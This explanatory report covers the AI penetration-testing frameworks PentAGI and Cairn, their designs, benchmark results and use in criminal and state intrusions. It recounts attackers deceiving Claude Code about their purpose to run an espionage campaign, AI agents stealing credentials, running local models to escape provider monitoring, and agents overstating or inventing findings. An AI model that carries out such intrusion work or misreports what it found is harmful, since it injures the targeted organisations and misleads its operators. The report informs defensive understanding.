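# PentAGI and Cairn in Real Intrusions Since August 2026

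## AI penetration testing and its criminal use before August 2026

PentAGI and Cairn are openly published programs that use artificial intelligence to run penetration tests. A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. On 30 October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers, and Mandiant, the Google business that investigates breaches for victims, named both programs among the tools that criminals and spies have used against real targets since late August.

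People were applying AI to penetration testing and intrusions before PentAGI and Cairn. Researchers had been trying to automate penetration tests with language models since 2023. By August 2026, threat actors (people or groups who attack systems without permission) had been using AI in intrusions for more than a year. An intrusion here means unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems; scans and failed attempts do not count.

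A penetration test starts with an agreement about which systems the tester may touch and which actions are off limits. The tester then does reconnaissance, working out which machines respond on the network and what software they run. Next, the tester looks for known flaws in that software, careless settings and default passwords that nobody changed, and tries to use them to get in. The first machine is seldom the most interesting one, so testers usually search it for stored passwords and use those to reach others. At the end, they write up what they found and how to fix it.

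An intruder follows the same steps as a penetration tester, but without the agreement or the final report. Permission doesn't change the traffic a scanner sends, and a program can't reliably check for it. A good testing tool is therefore also a good intrusion tool, and banning such tools outright would hurt defenders. Legitimate demand is large. In a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS, 61% of security practitioners reported using AI in red-team work, where defenders play the attacker. Baccio cites the survey in *Is cyber missing the marque*, a newsletter from Cisco's threat research group Talos.

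### Agents, frameworks and second attempts

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It can draft a plausible plan for testing a server, but a person has to carry out the plan and type the results back in. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, runs it through a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next action. If a login attempt fails, the error message becomes part of the input for the model's next choice.

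The loop matters so much because it lets the agent retry failed steps. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps and each one works 95% of the time. If any single failure ends the attempt, the attack has about a 36% chance of success (0.95^20). If the agent can notice a failed step and try it once more, the chance that a step fails both times is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), and the attack's chance of success rises to about 95%.

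That second figure assumes that attempts are independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. Real failures often share a cause, and a firewall that stops the first attempt will probably stop an identical second one. If retries fix only half of the failed steps, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole chain about 60% of the time. The agent also has to recognise that it failed, which is harder than it sounds. The figures therefore illustrate why feedback helps, but they are not an estimate of how often any real agent succeeds.

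Long jobs are also difficult because a model can take in only so much text at once, and a few hours of scan results easily exceed that limit. An agentic framework is a program that gives one or more models tools, memory, tasks and a way to divide work. The operator, who sets the target and the goal, may then have little to do until results come back.

### From PentestGPT to a live network

Deng, Liu and colleagues encountered the memory problem early, in *PentestGPT* (2023). They first passed text back and forth between test machines and the chatbots of the day. The models had a good "intuition" for the next move, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), but lost track of the session as it grew. To address this, the team split the work among three modules: one to reason about the overall state of the test, one to generate concrete steps and one to condense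 the tools' output.

PentestGPT was tested on a benchmark of 182 sub-tasks and on HackTheBox, a training site that hosts deliberately vulnerable machines. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that it completed 4 of 10 chosen machines for $131.50 in model fees, which put it among the top 1% of a community of more than 670,000 members.

It is hard to tell how much of that PentestGPT did itself, because a person was working with it. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) examines one of the published demonstrations and points out that the user worked out, without help from PentestGPT, that a firewall was making a tool fail. An agent has to handle that kind of feedback by itself.

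Removing the human operator did not help much at first. In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) built a largely autonomous program on OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared it with using the same model by hand through a chat window. On three HackTheBox machines, both approaches completed 15 to 25% of the sub-tasks, with the autonomous program slightly ahead. It cost $96.20 in total, compared with $20 for a month's chat subscription.

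In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (December 2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues tested ten professionals and several AI frameworks on a university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals, and a researcher watched them and could stop them at any time.

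The team built one of the frameworks, ARTEMIS, for the purpose. A supervisor model works through a long to-do list and starts sub-agents for individual jobs, up to eight at once in these runs. A separate module writes each sub-agent's instructions. Another checks that every claimed weakness is relevant and new, then tries to reproduce it before submitting it. If the supervisor stops too early, the framework summarises the work so far, clears the model's memory and starts a fresh session. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours this way, and the researchers scored the first ten. OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes.

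Every valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. It earned further points for technical complexity, which combined how hard the weakness was to detect and how hard it was to exploit. Findings that a participant had confirmed without exploiting lost a little on the exploitation side. Six of the 15 entries show the pattern:

| Rank | Entry | Submitted | Valid | Score |
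|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human tester | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human tester | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS, which placed second overall, would also have placed second on severity alone, but third on complexity alone.

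The three GPT-5 rows are better evidence of what a framework contributes, because the same model scored 53.2, 38.6 or 19.4 depending on the program around it. On Cybench, a set of short, self-contained hacking puzzles, the gap nearly vanished. GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler framework, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. ARTEMIS kept the work organised over many hours, which matters on a large network but hardly at all on a small puzzle, and it added no security knowledge to the model. Consistent with this, when the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints of varying strength about four weaknesses that human testers had found and it had missed, it found each at least once, so the difficulty was mostly in spotting them.

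ARTEMIS also misread feedback in one case, reporting a successful login because the server had returned a success code, although the server had only sent it back to the login page. It struggled with graphical interfaces too, and missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found through one. But working in plain text helped it get into an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to load. None of the ten professionals got into that server.

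The GPT-5 version, which came seventh, cost $18 an hour, the paper's headline figure, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Both AI figures include only model fees, not the wages of whoever was monitoring the system.

The study has a larger gap as evidence about crime. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked, which is help real intruders don't get. Ten hours is also short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks, and the team had too few runs for statistical tests. However, all the models date from 2025 or earlier and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are better read as a lower bound.

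Lin and colleagues made ARTEMIS available for anyone to use. They argued that defenders need affordable tools, and that one more release adds little risk when similar tools already exist and are easy to build. This argument is fair for any single release but weaker for all of them together, since every publisher can make it while the number of free attack frameworks, including PentAGI and Cairn, keeps growing.

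### Misuse from September 2025 onwards

Threat actors were already using AI in intrusions in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People had still closely directed the AI-assisted intrusions that the company identified in June 2025.

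The attackers had written their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It broke each operation into small technical tasks, handed them to sub-agents and tracked progress over several days. It relied mostly on ordinary open-source penetration testing tools. The AI mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and lied to the model about what the work was for. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

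Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its report gives two worked examples. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was therefore at most about 14%.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* records scepticism about the estimate. Outsiders can do little to check it, because Anthropic inferred it from the volume and rhythm of requests to its own service, named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for. The share of work also doesn't measure importance, since people used their few minutes on the operation to make the decisions that shaped it.

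Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check everything. This account is easier to believe because it weakens Anthropic's own headline claim. ARTEMIS had the same weakness in authorized testing.

By spring 2026 attackers no longer had to write their own framework. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked actor that used two published tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor paired Hexstrike with a memory system that recorded what the agent had learned about the target, and the agent switched between reconnaissance tools based on that record. Strix, a multi-agent framework, looked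 for weaknesses and verified them. GTIG described this as discovery work and did not tie it to a completed intrusion. It is still the earlier case most similar to the later use of PentAGI and Cairn, because the attackers used ready-made testing tools.

The 8 September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 that went further. Mandiant investigators traced the theft of thousands of credentials (passwords and other secrets that grant access) to an actor who was probably after money. The theft took less than six hours. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the credentials belonged to third parties, not to the organisation whose systems the attacker was using.

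SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, agent instructions and prepared playbooks. The agents scanned for targets and collected credentials, fixing their own errors and changing network addresses without an operator. The traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate.

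GTIG stated in the same report that it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild. The report's two claims are consistent if "fully autonomous" means the entire operation, since a person gained the first access and wrote the playbooks, and the agents ran the part in between. The distinction may offer defenders little comfort, as John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, expects criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to."

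SiliconANGLE also reports that GTIG suspected another China-linked group, UNC6508, of running open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside cloud accounts it had broken into. Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because every request went through its service, but a developer can't see the requests sent to a model running on a stolen server.

The group that Talos tracks as UAT-10147 is a more ordinary example of criminals using AI. *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE* (Chen, 2026), published on 20 August, describes the malware the group leaves on its victims' machines, a hidden access program for several operating systems that can also disable security software. The group's Chinese-speaking members break into web servers for money, stealing data and manipulating search engine results. Their targets have included government, media, technology and gaming organisations.

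Here the attackers used the AI largely for writing and troubleshooting. It produced step-by-step attack guides and scripts that tried to exploit known flaws and checked whether the attempts had worked, and it probably helped with parts of the malware. ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes Chen's description of the result as "semiautonomous offensive orchestration." The published accounts give less detail about what the people did, but "semiautonomous" implies that they still directed the operation and used the AI for parts of it.

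One outside expert whom ReversingLabs interviewed credited the AI with letting a small group work from a list of some 170,000 web addresses. That seems to give the AI too much credit, because criminals compiled lists of that size with ordinary scanners long before language models existed. The harder question is how many of those addresses the group could use.

Talos obtained a server that the group had left exposed. Chen (2026), in *Countering AI with AI*, used it to reconstruct an operation against a Vietnamese government server, including attempts to guess passwords and exploit web applications. ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147's Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) reports that the exposed server held 6,360 files, more than 200 of them with strong signs of AI help, and logs of scans against more than 650,000 systems. The confirmed break-ins used old flaws for which fixes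 already existed. In one batch of 13,028 servers running the same hosting software, the group ran commands on 24 (under 0.2%).

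## What PentAGI is and how it works

PentAGI is a ready-made framework, whereas UAT-10147 used AI to put its scripts together piece by piece. An operator installs PentAGI on a server, connects it to a language model, types in a target and a goal, and can then leave it to plan and run the attack. The name stands for "Penetration testing Artificial General Intelligence", which is an exaggeration. PentAGI has no model of its own, and its results depend heavily on the one the operator connects.

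### Origins and growth

A group called VXControl develops PentAGI and publishes it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its main page there, VXControl's *PentAGI*, describes it as a tool for security professionals, researchers and enthusiasts. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose, change it, sell it and redistribute it as long as they keep the copyright notice. VXControl also offers cloud services, including threat intelligence and premium features, that require a separate licence key.

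The release notes for PentAGI 2.0 name three core developers. Dmitry Nagibin is responsible for the architecture and the agents, Sergey Kozyrenko for the web interface, and Andrei Zavgorodnii for the knowledge graph, an optional part of the program's memory. More than a dozen outside contributors have added features and fixes.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates PentAGI's GitHub repository to 6 January 2025. VXControl's *Releases* lists the first public alpha the next day, with a warning against using it in production. A beta followed in June 2025, and version 1.0, which the developers called "production ready", came out on 31 December. Version 2.0 followed in spring 2026. In July, DEV.co's *pentagi* listed version 2.1.0, released on 29 May, as the latest.

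In March 2025 the project had 105 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and 19 forks, which are independent copies that others can change and distribute. A year later it had 13,544 stars and 1,688 forks, and by early July 2026 it had about 18,500 stars and 2,500 forks. Starring a project takes little effort, so star counts measure attention better than use. Forks matter more in practice because VXControl can't recall them.

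That already mattered in spring 2026, when the developers audited the code for licence conflicts. One fork preserves a notice in which VXControl promised to restore access to the source code within a week. On 29 March, the developers also collapsed the project's history into a single entry to settle a licensing matter. GitHub therefore no longer shows who changed what during the first 15 months, although a separate file credits the contributors.

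### From a goal to a list of jobs

In PentAGI, a flow is a whole engagement. It contains tasks, each task contains subtasks, and each subtask contains actions, such as running one command or making one web search. The hierarchy is meant to break a vague goal ("find the serious weaknesses in this web application") into jobs small enough for an agent to finish.

Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator with three specialists: a researcher, a developer and an executor. That matches the diagram on the project page, but the program's settings define 13 agent types. Most are the same kind of language model with different instructions and tools. The operator can give each type its own model, for example a cheap one for searching and a stronger one for planning.

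Planning starts with an agent called the generator, which writes the first list of subtasks. It can look at the target, search the web and consult records of earlier tests before it does so. As results come in, a second agent, the refiner, adds, rewrites, removes or reorders subtasks. If an early scan finds no login page, for example, the refiner can drop the subtask of testing one. PentAGI's *autonomous testing*, a documentation page, describes how the other agents then carry out the list:

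| Agent | What it does | Default limit on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Primary agent | Coordinates the work and hands it to specialists | 100 |
| Pentester | Runs security tools against the target and checks weaknesses | 100 |
| Coder | Writes scripts, including code that exploits a weakness | 100 |
| Installer | Adds and configures missing tools | 100 |
| Searcher | Looks up software, known flaws and documentation | 20 |
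| Memorist | Retrieves results from earlier work | 20 |
| Adviser | Suggests another approach when an agent is stuck | 20 |
| Reflector | Corrects an agent that stops using its tools properly | 20 |

The specialists can also pass work to each other without going back to the primary agent. For example, the pentester can ask the coder for a script, and the coder can ask the installer for a missing software library. This makes the system flexible but also gives the agents more ways to waste time.

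Several additions in version 2.0 deal with that waste. If an agent makes the same tool call three times in a row, PentAGI inserts a message telling it to try something else. After seven identical calls, PentAGI ends the loop with an error. When an agent nears its overall limit, PentAGI tells it to finish the job and hand over what it has.

Two further checks are off by default. One has a planner write three to seven steps before a specialist begins. The other brings in the adviser after five identical tool calls or ten calls in total. VXControl recommends both for models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It reports that in its own tests with one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the checks doubled the quality of the results but used two to three times as much time and text.

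### Where the commands run

The agents run their commands in containers, which are isolated environments that behave much like small separate computers. The standard container for testing uses Kali Linux, an operating system for security work, and includes more than 20 established tools for jobs such as scanning networks and testing databases. PentAGI's contribution is choosing among these tools, running them and interpreting the results.

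The containers, which VXControl advertises as "complete isolation", keep a faulty tool or a hostile file from damaging the computer that runs PentAGI. They do not keep the agents away from other people's systems, because the agents have to reach a target over the network to test it. A tester who wants to keep PentAGI within the agreed scope would have to restrict which systems it can reach over the network.

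For sensitive work, VXControl recommends running the containers on a different server from the main program. Version 2.0 also has an option that reduces isolation by connecting the containers directly to the host computer's network. Some attack techniques need this because the target has to connect back to the tester.

### Memory and records

PentAGI condenses long command outputs and web pages to at most 8 kilobytes, a few pages of text, to stay within the limit on what a model can read at once. It also replaces older parts of an agent's conversation with summaries, while keeping up to 50 kilobytes of the latest part. When summarising tool output, the model is instructed to keep errors, file locations and web addresses, the details a later step is most likely to need.

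Summaries still lose information. Before version 2.0, PentAGI sometimes summarised text that it had already summarised, which degraded the record in long flows. The developers have fixed that bug, but an agent can miss a detail that the model left out of even a good summary because it seemed unimportant at the time.

The fuller results go into a database that the agents can search by meaning, so a search for problems with login forms can find an earlier note about "authentication pages". The agents store working code, installation guides and test results there, so a later flow can reuse them. The optional knowledge graph also records relationships, such as which tool worked against which weakness. PentAGI "learns" only in the sense that its agents can look up old notes, since none of this retrains the model.

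The operator can use a web interface to watch each task's status, the commands and their output, the agents' stated reasons and any screenshots. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) also describes a graph of the full attack chain. A dashboard shows model costs by flow and by agent. At the end, the operator can read the findings on screen or download them as a Markdown or PDF report.

PentAGI keeps all commands and their outputs in its database. This record is useful documentation for an authorised tester and could be very good evidence for an investigator who obtains a criminal's server. By default, only someone on the same machine can open the web interface, so an operator normally has to change a setting to expose it, but Talos found more than 700 instances reachable from the internet in November 2026.

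### Which models it can use

PentAGI works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and with Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock. Since version 2.0, it has also worked directly with the Chinese model families DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen. It can use other services that follow OpenAI's API format, or a model running on the operator's own hardware.

VXControl publishes a configuration for running PentAGI without a cloud provider. It runs Qwen3.5-27B on four RTX 5090 graphics cards and, by the developers' measurements, supports at least 12 flows at once. They intend it for closed networks, where a client may forbid sending data about its systems to an outside company. An intruder could use it to avoid a model provider's monitoring.

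That independence probably leads to weaker results. *PentestChain*, a September 2026 paper on cheaper automated testing, notes that PentAGI accepts local models but assumes a premium one for serious work. The paper also criticises the published frameworks it reviews, including PentAGI, for not reporting the dollar cost of an engagement. PentAGI's dashboard shows operators what they have spent, but only once an engagement is under way.

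### Where a person can step in

The operator always chooses the target and the goal. PentAGI can then run unattended, but the operator can also pause a flow, change the model and resume with new instructions. In an optional mode, the primary agent can ask the operator a question and use the answer. PentAGI also has an assistant, a chat in which a person directs the work step by step and can decide whether the assistant may use the specialist agents.

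The question mode is weaker than an approval system because asking is one of the primary agent's tools, and the model decides when to use it. If it does not recognise a step as risky, it may carry on without asking. A tester who needs to approve every exploit would do better to work through the assistant.

PentAGI's *first pentest*, a beginner's guide, tells users to test only systems they own or have explicit written permission to test. PentAGI cannot reliably check whether they comply.

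A later version of VXControl's *PentAGI* page adds that the program has no library of predefined attack campaigns, so it is a poor fit for a company that wants to replay a particular group's known methods. The agents plan each flow afresh from the goal, using whatever they can retrieve from memory.

### An authorised test in a laboratory

This example is invented, but it uses PentAGI's documented roles and settings and a weakness from the beginner's guide. A tester owns a laboratory machine that runs a practice web shop with deliberate flaws. The tester enters the machine's address, asks PentAGI to find serious weaknesses, states that no other machine is in scope and turns on the question mode.

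The generator looks at the shop's front page and writes four subtasks: map the site, test the login page, test file uploads and write up the results. The primary agent hands the first one to the pentester, which runs a scanner in its container. The scan shows that the shop has no file uploads but lets visitors sort products by price or name. The refiner removes the upload subtask and adds one for the sorting feature.

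Sorting is reasonable to test because the shop has to pass the visitor's choice to its database. If it does this carelessly, the database may treat part of the visitor's input as an instruction. The pentester picks a tool that checks for this flaw, but the tool stops with an error. The pentester runs it twice more without changing anything and gets the same error each time.

PentAGI now instructs the pentester to try another approach. The pentester passes the error to the adviser, which identifies a software component that the tool needs and the container lacks. The installer looks up the component, adds it and records how. On the next attempt the tool works, and changes in the shop's replies show that the database is running the visitor's input as commands.

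Retrying alone would never have fixed this because all three failures had the same cause. The agents recovered because one of them changed the conditions and the error message made clear what had gone wrong.

The primary agent then asks whether to read customer records from the database as further proof. The tester declines, since the weakness is already clear. In the guide's version of this scenario, PentAGI goes on to extract an administrator's password automatically.

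The final report lists the database weakness and a second one in the shop's search form. The tester checks both by hand and finds that the second is a mistake, because the page repeats a visitor's text in a harmless form. PentAGI had received no error message to prompt its agents to look again. Mistakes of this kind are common enough to affect PentAGI's measured results.

### How well it performs

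Few independent measurements of PentAGI exist. The most useful is in *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes et al., May 2026), a paper by researchers at the Portuguese security company Ethiack and the University of Notre Dame. It compares PentAGI 2.0.0 with the published framework Strix and the general coding agent Claude Code.

PentAGI and Strix each ran with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Claude Code ran only with Sonnet. The targets were three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 60, 28 and 20 known weaknesses, 108 in all. Each combination of agent and model ran three times per target, always from a clean installation with default settings. The agents received the target's web address but not its source code.

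The researchers scored what each system reported, using two main measures. Precision is the share of reported weaknesses that are real, and recall is the share of known weaknesses that the system reports. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system reports 40 weaknesses across the three applications and 30 of them are real. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 28% (30 of 108) and its F1 score is about 41%. Low recall reduces the F1 score, so a system can't score well by reporting only a few obvious flaws.

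A smaller language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, matched the reports to the list of known weaknesses, and each weakness could count only once. The model made about one mistake on average on 50 findings that security researchers had already judged. PentAGI writes a continuous report, while the other two produce itemised lists, so two more agents extracted PentAGI's findings and checked them against its report. This extra step could have introduced errors that affected only PentAGI.

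Claude Code had the best overall score, the lowest cost and the shortest running time. PentAGI came second overall and first on severity, which gives more points for more dangerous weaknesses. It was slower and more expensive than Claude Code, and it produced the most false positives (reports of weaknesses that weren't there). Strix produced fewer false positives but missed more real weaknesses. No system found everything in a single run.

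With Sonnet as the model for both, PentAGI's F1 score was 12.35% higher than Strix's and its recall was 17.28% higher. If the two systems were equally good, an F1 gap that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The gap was about twice the typical variation between runs. With only three runs of each system, this is decent but not conclusive evidence that PentAGI found more.

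PentAGI's main weakness is that combining findings from repeated runs can make its report worse. When Conde and colleagues pooled the findings from three runs, PentAGI with Sonnet added so many new false positives that its F1 score fell on two of the three applications. Strix with Sonnet nearly doubled its recall in the same test and remained fairly precise.

PentAGI's low precision would matter less to an intruder than to a tester, who has to defend every finding to a client, whereas an intruder may need only one that works. The low precision therefore doesn't fully offset the concern raised by PentAGI's high severity score. However, false leads still take up an intruder's time, and every failed attempt sends traffic that a defender might notice.

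In the 2026 test, Claude Code, a general coding agent, beat both specialised frameworks even when all three used the same model. In Lin and colleagues' study, by contrast, ARTEMIS had easily beaten a general coding agent. Claude Code did have extra instructions casting it as a penetration testing expert, and the researchers warn against reading the results as a definitive ranking. But as general agents get better at long jobs, a framework like PentAGI probably adds less skill. It still offers the convenience of having the tools, records and interface in one package.

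The choice of model also clearly affected the results. Sonnet performed best, while DeepSeek and Qwen reported fewer weaknesses and missed more. Newer models have since replaced all four tested models, so an operator in autumn 2026 could probably do better with the same framework. The test used one model for every role and kept the default settings, which left PentAGI's optional planning and monitoring off, so it did not cover the configurations VXControl recommends for smaller models.

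These results concern finding weaknesses in web applications built for practice. The test did not measure whether PentAGI could move between machines on a company's network, stay unnoticed or steal data, so it gives no success rate for intrusions. The applications were also public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of their flaws. PentAGI might find a smaller share of the flaws in an unfamiliar system.

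## What Cairn is and how it works

Cairn has one type of agent, which its developers call a worker, and no fixed plan, whereas PentAGI divides a test among 13 types of agent. Several workers explore a target at once and post their findings to a shared board, which guides what they try next. The project's GitHub page, oritera's *Cairn*, describes the program as a "general-purpose problem-solving engine" and penetration testing as the first field in which the developers have proved it.

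### Origin and licence

Cairn is hosted on GitHub under the account oritera. Its developers entered a Chinese penetration testing contest in April 2026 as team Bytex. ara.so's *Cairn AI Automated Penetration Testing System* (2026), a third-party listing, links the team to a laboratory named 起零衍迹 (Qiling Yanji). The code was public by 23 April, when Snyk's *cairn-ai-pentest* (2026), a security audit of an unofficial add-on, mentioned the repository. By late May the project had 1,212 stars, according to SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*.

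Cairn is released under version 3 of the GNU AGPL. Anyone may use and change the code, but a person who distributes a changed version, or lets others use one over a network, must offer those users its source code under the same licence. Companies that don't want to do this can ask the developers for a commercial licence. PentAGI's MIT licence doesn't require sharing source code, but this difference hardly affects criminal use because intruders have little reason to comply with either licence.

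According to the project page, users should run Cairn only where they have explicit authorisation. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, examined control panels that operators had left open to the internet and found many seemingly legitimate red-team operations alongside malicious ones.

Other software has the same name. Trailhead Security sells a testing engine called Cairn, which is easy to confuse with this one because it also uses AI agents. Trailhead's engine runs several established scanners in parallel and has a language model sort their findings. Cairn is also a tabletop role-playing game, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* lists several programs for it.

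### Penetration testing as a search

State-space search is a method for problems with a known start, a clear goal and an unknown route between them. A state describes the situation at one moment, and a move turns one state into another. The searcher needs a way to recognise the goal and a rule for choosing which state to explore next. In a penetration test, the state is what the tester knows and can access. A move might be a scan or a login attempt, and the goal might be to read a particular file.

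Choosing what to explore matters because the number of possible paths multiplies with each step. A search with four steps and five options at each has 625 possible paths (5^4), and trying them all takes 780 moves (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). If the searcher keeps only the best two options at each position, 16 paths remain (2^4) and the search takes 30 moves (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). The searcher still has to judge five options at each of 15 positions, but judging an option usually takes less time than trying it.

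The rule saves work but can discard the right option. If only one path reaches the goal and the rule keeps the correct option 90% of the time at each step, that path has about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of surviving all four steps and a 35% chance of surviving ten. A good search program therefore needs a way to return to options it discarded.

Automated attack planning is much older than language models. The penetration testing industry has used it commercially since 2010, according to Hoffmann's *Simulated Penetration Testing*. Those planners work on a model of the network prepared in advance, and Hoffmann points out that they don't account for how little a real attacker knows at the start. An intruder has no such model and discovers most of the available moves along the way.

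Language models help with this because they can suggest a sensible next move from incomplete information. But as of March 2026, fully automated penetration testing was still a significant research challenge, according to *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

### Facts, intents and hints

Cairn records the state of its search as a graph, a set of linked entries that grows from the starting point towards the goal. A fact is a confirmed finding, such as which software a server runs. An intent is a direction that no worker has explored yet. The operator can add a hint at any time, and the workers consider it when they next read the board.

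Every worker can do three kinds of task:

- In a bootstrap task, at the start of a project, a worker tries to solve the whole problem directly. An easy target may need no further search.
- In a reason task, a worker reads the entire graph and decides whether the goal has been met. If it hasn't, the worker can propose new intents.
- In an explore task, a worker claims one intent, tries it and reports one fact.

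A program called the dispatcher schedules these tasks. Only the dispatcher writes to the board, using the results that the workers return, and a separate server keeps the graph consistent. The workers never message each other. The developers call this arrangement stigmergy, a term from biology for the way ants coordinate through the scent trails they leave.

Cairn's workers read written findings, and a language model judges which directions look promising. The contest organiser's page, Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, credits Cairn with an "ant colony algorithm", but that term usually means a method in which numerical trail strengths steer the search, and the project page describes no such method. Some classical search methods guarantee the shortest route on a complete map, but Cairn can't because it has neither a complete map nor a precise measure of distance to the goal.

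In an invented example, the target is a practice server in an authorised laboratory, and the goal is to read a marked file. The bootstrap worker fails to reach the file but reports that the server hosts a website and a password-protected file store. A reason task produces two intents, one for each service, and two workers explore them.

The worker on the file store fails to get in but reports that the store accepts only one username. The worker on the website finds an old backup containing a password but no username. A new reason task reads both facts and proposes trying the username and password together. A third worker does so, opens the file store and reads the file. The first worker's failed attempt provides the username, although the workers never exchange messages.

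Running several workers saves time but doesn't reduce the total work. In the earlier example with 30 moves, one worker would need 30 rounds if every move took equally long. Four workers would need eight rounds, with two of them idle in the first round because only two moves are available. The model fees would be roughly the same.

The search stops when a bootstrap or reason task marks the goal as met. This is reliable only if the goal is easy to check. A worker can confirm that it has read a specific file, but "find the serious weaknesses" has no obvious end, so the model may stop too early or keep going with little benefit. The project page lists no limit on time or cost. Persistence can help an attacker. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, reports that in one case Cairn's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw after a day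 of failed attempts.

Each worker is a complete coding agent, and the operator can choose Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Pi. Cairn relies on these agents, which other people maintain, to run commands and correct errors, and adds a shared record and a scheduler.

Workers normally run in containers, one for each project. A later copy of the *Cairn* page, from August 2026, also describes a local mode without containers. In that mode the agents run without a sandbox and have the same permissions as the user who starts them, so a mistaken command could damage that user's files. Like PentAGI, Cairn does not limit which outside systems the agents may attack in either mode.

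### A shared board compared with fixed roles

Cairn's developers reject preset roles on principle. According to Tencent Cloud's summary, they believe such roles project human limitations onto machines. This view has some merit. Human teams specialise because few people are expert in everything, whereas PentAGI's specialists are mostly the same language model with different instructions.

Roles still have practical advantages, because each can have its own model, instructions and limits. This should work well for routine tests with familiar stages and a report at the end. Conde and colleagues' test of PentAGI did not include Cairn, so the points that follow are expectations based on the two designs.

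Cairn should do better than PentAGI on problems that require combining findings from unrelated places. Each reason task covers the whole graph, so agents don't have to pass clues to one another. If a worker gets stuck, the others can continue, and a later reason task can take up a direction that earlier ones passed over. In PentAGI, a specialist may see only what the agent that assigned its job included, unless it searches the program's memory.

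Reading the whole graph takes more computation as the graph grows. If a worker rereads every fact each time someone adds one, the workers will have read 5,050 entries in total by the hundredth fact (1 + 2 + ... + 100) and 20,100 by the two-hundredth, about four times as many. A long test of a large network could also produce more facts than a model can process at once. PentAGI's summaries reduce this problem but lose details.

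False facts are probably the more serious weakness. If a Cairn worker mistook a failed login for a successful one, as ARTEMIS once did, the login would go onto the board as a confirmed fact, and every later reason task would build on it. None of Cairn's three task types is specifically for verifying facts, although a worker that tried to use the login would probably discover the error. Facts can also go out of date, for example when an administrator changes a password.

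Human control is loose in both programs. PentAGI has an optional question mode, but the model decides when to ask. Cairn lets the operator send hints to the agents, which influence later choices but don't make a worker wait for approval before a risky step. Cairn's parallel exploration may also send a lot of traffic in a short time, which could disrupt a client's fragile systems or expose an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed.

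### The Tencent contest

The developers' main evidence for Cairn is its result in the second Tencent Cloud Hackathon penetration testing challenge. A security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent organised the contest. Teams build agents that attack deliberately vulnerable systems and collect flags, secret strings that prove success. The rules strictly limit manual work. The first edition, in November 2025, had 238 teams and 518 participants, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025). The second had 610 teams and 1,345 participants, by oritera's count.

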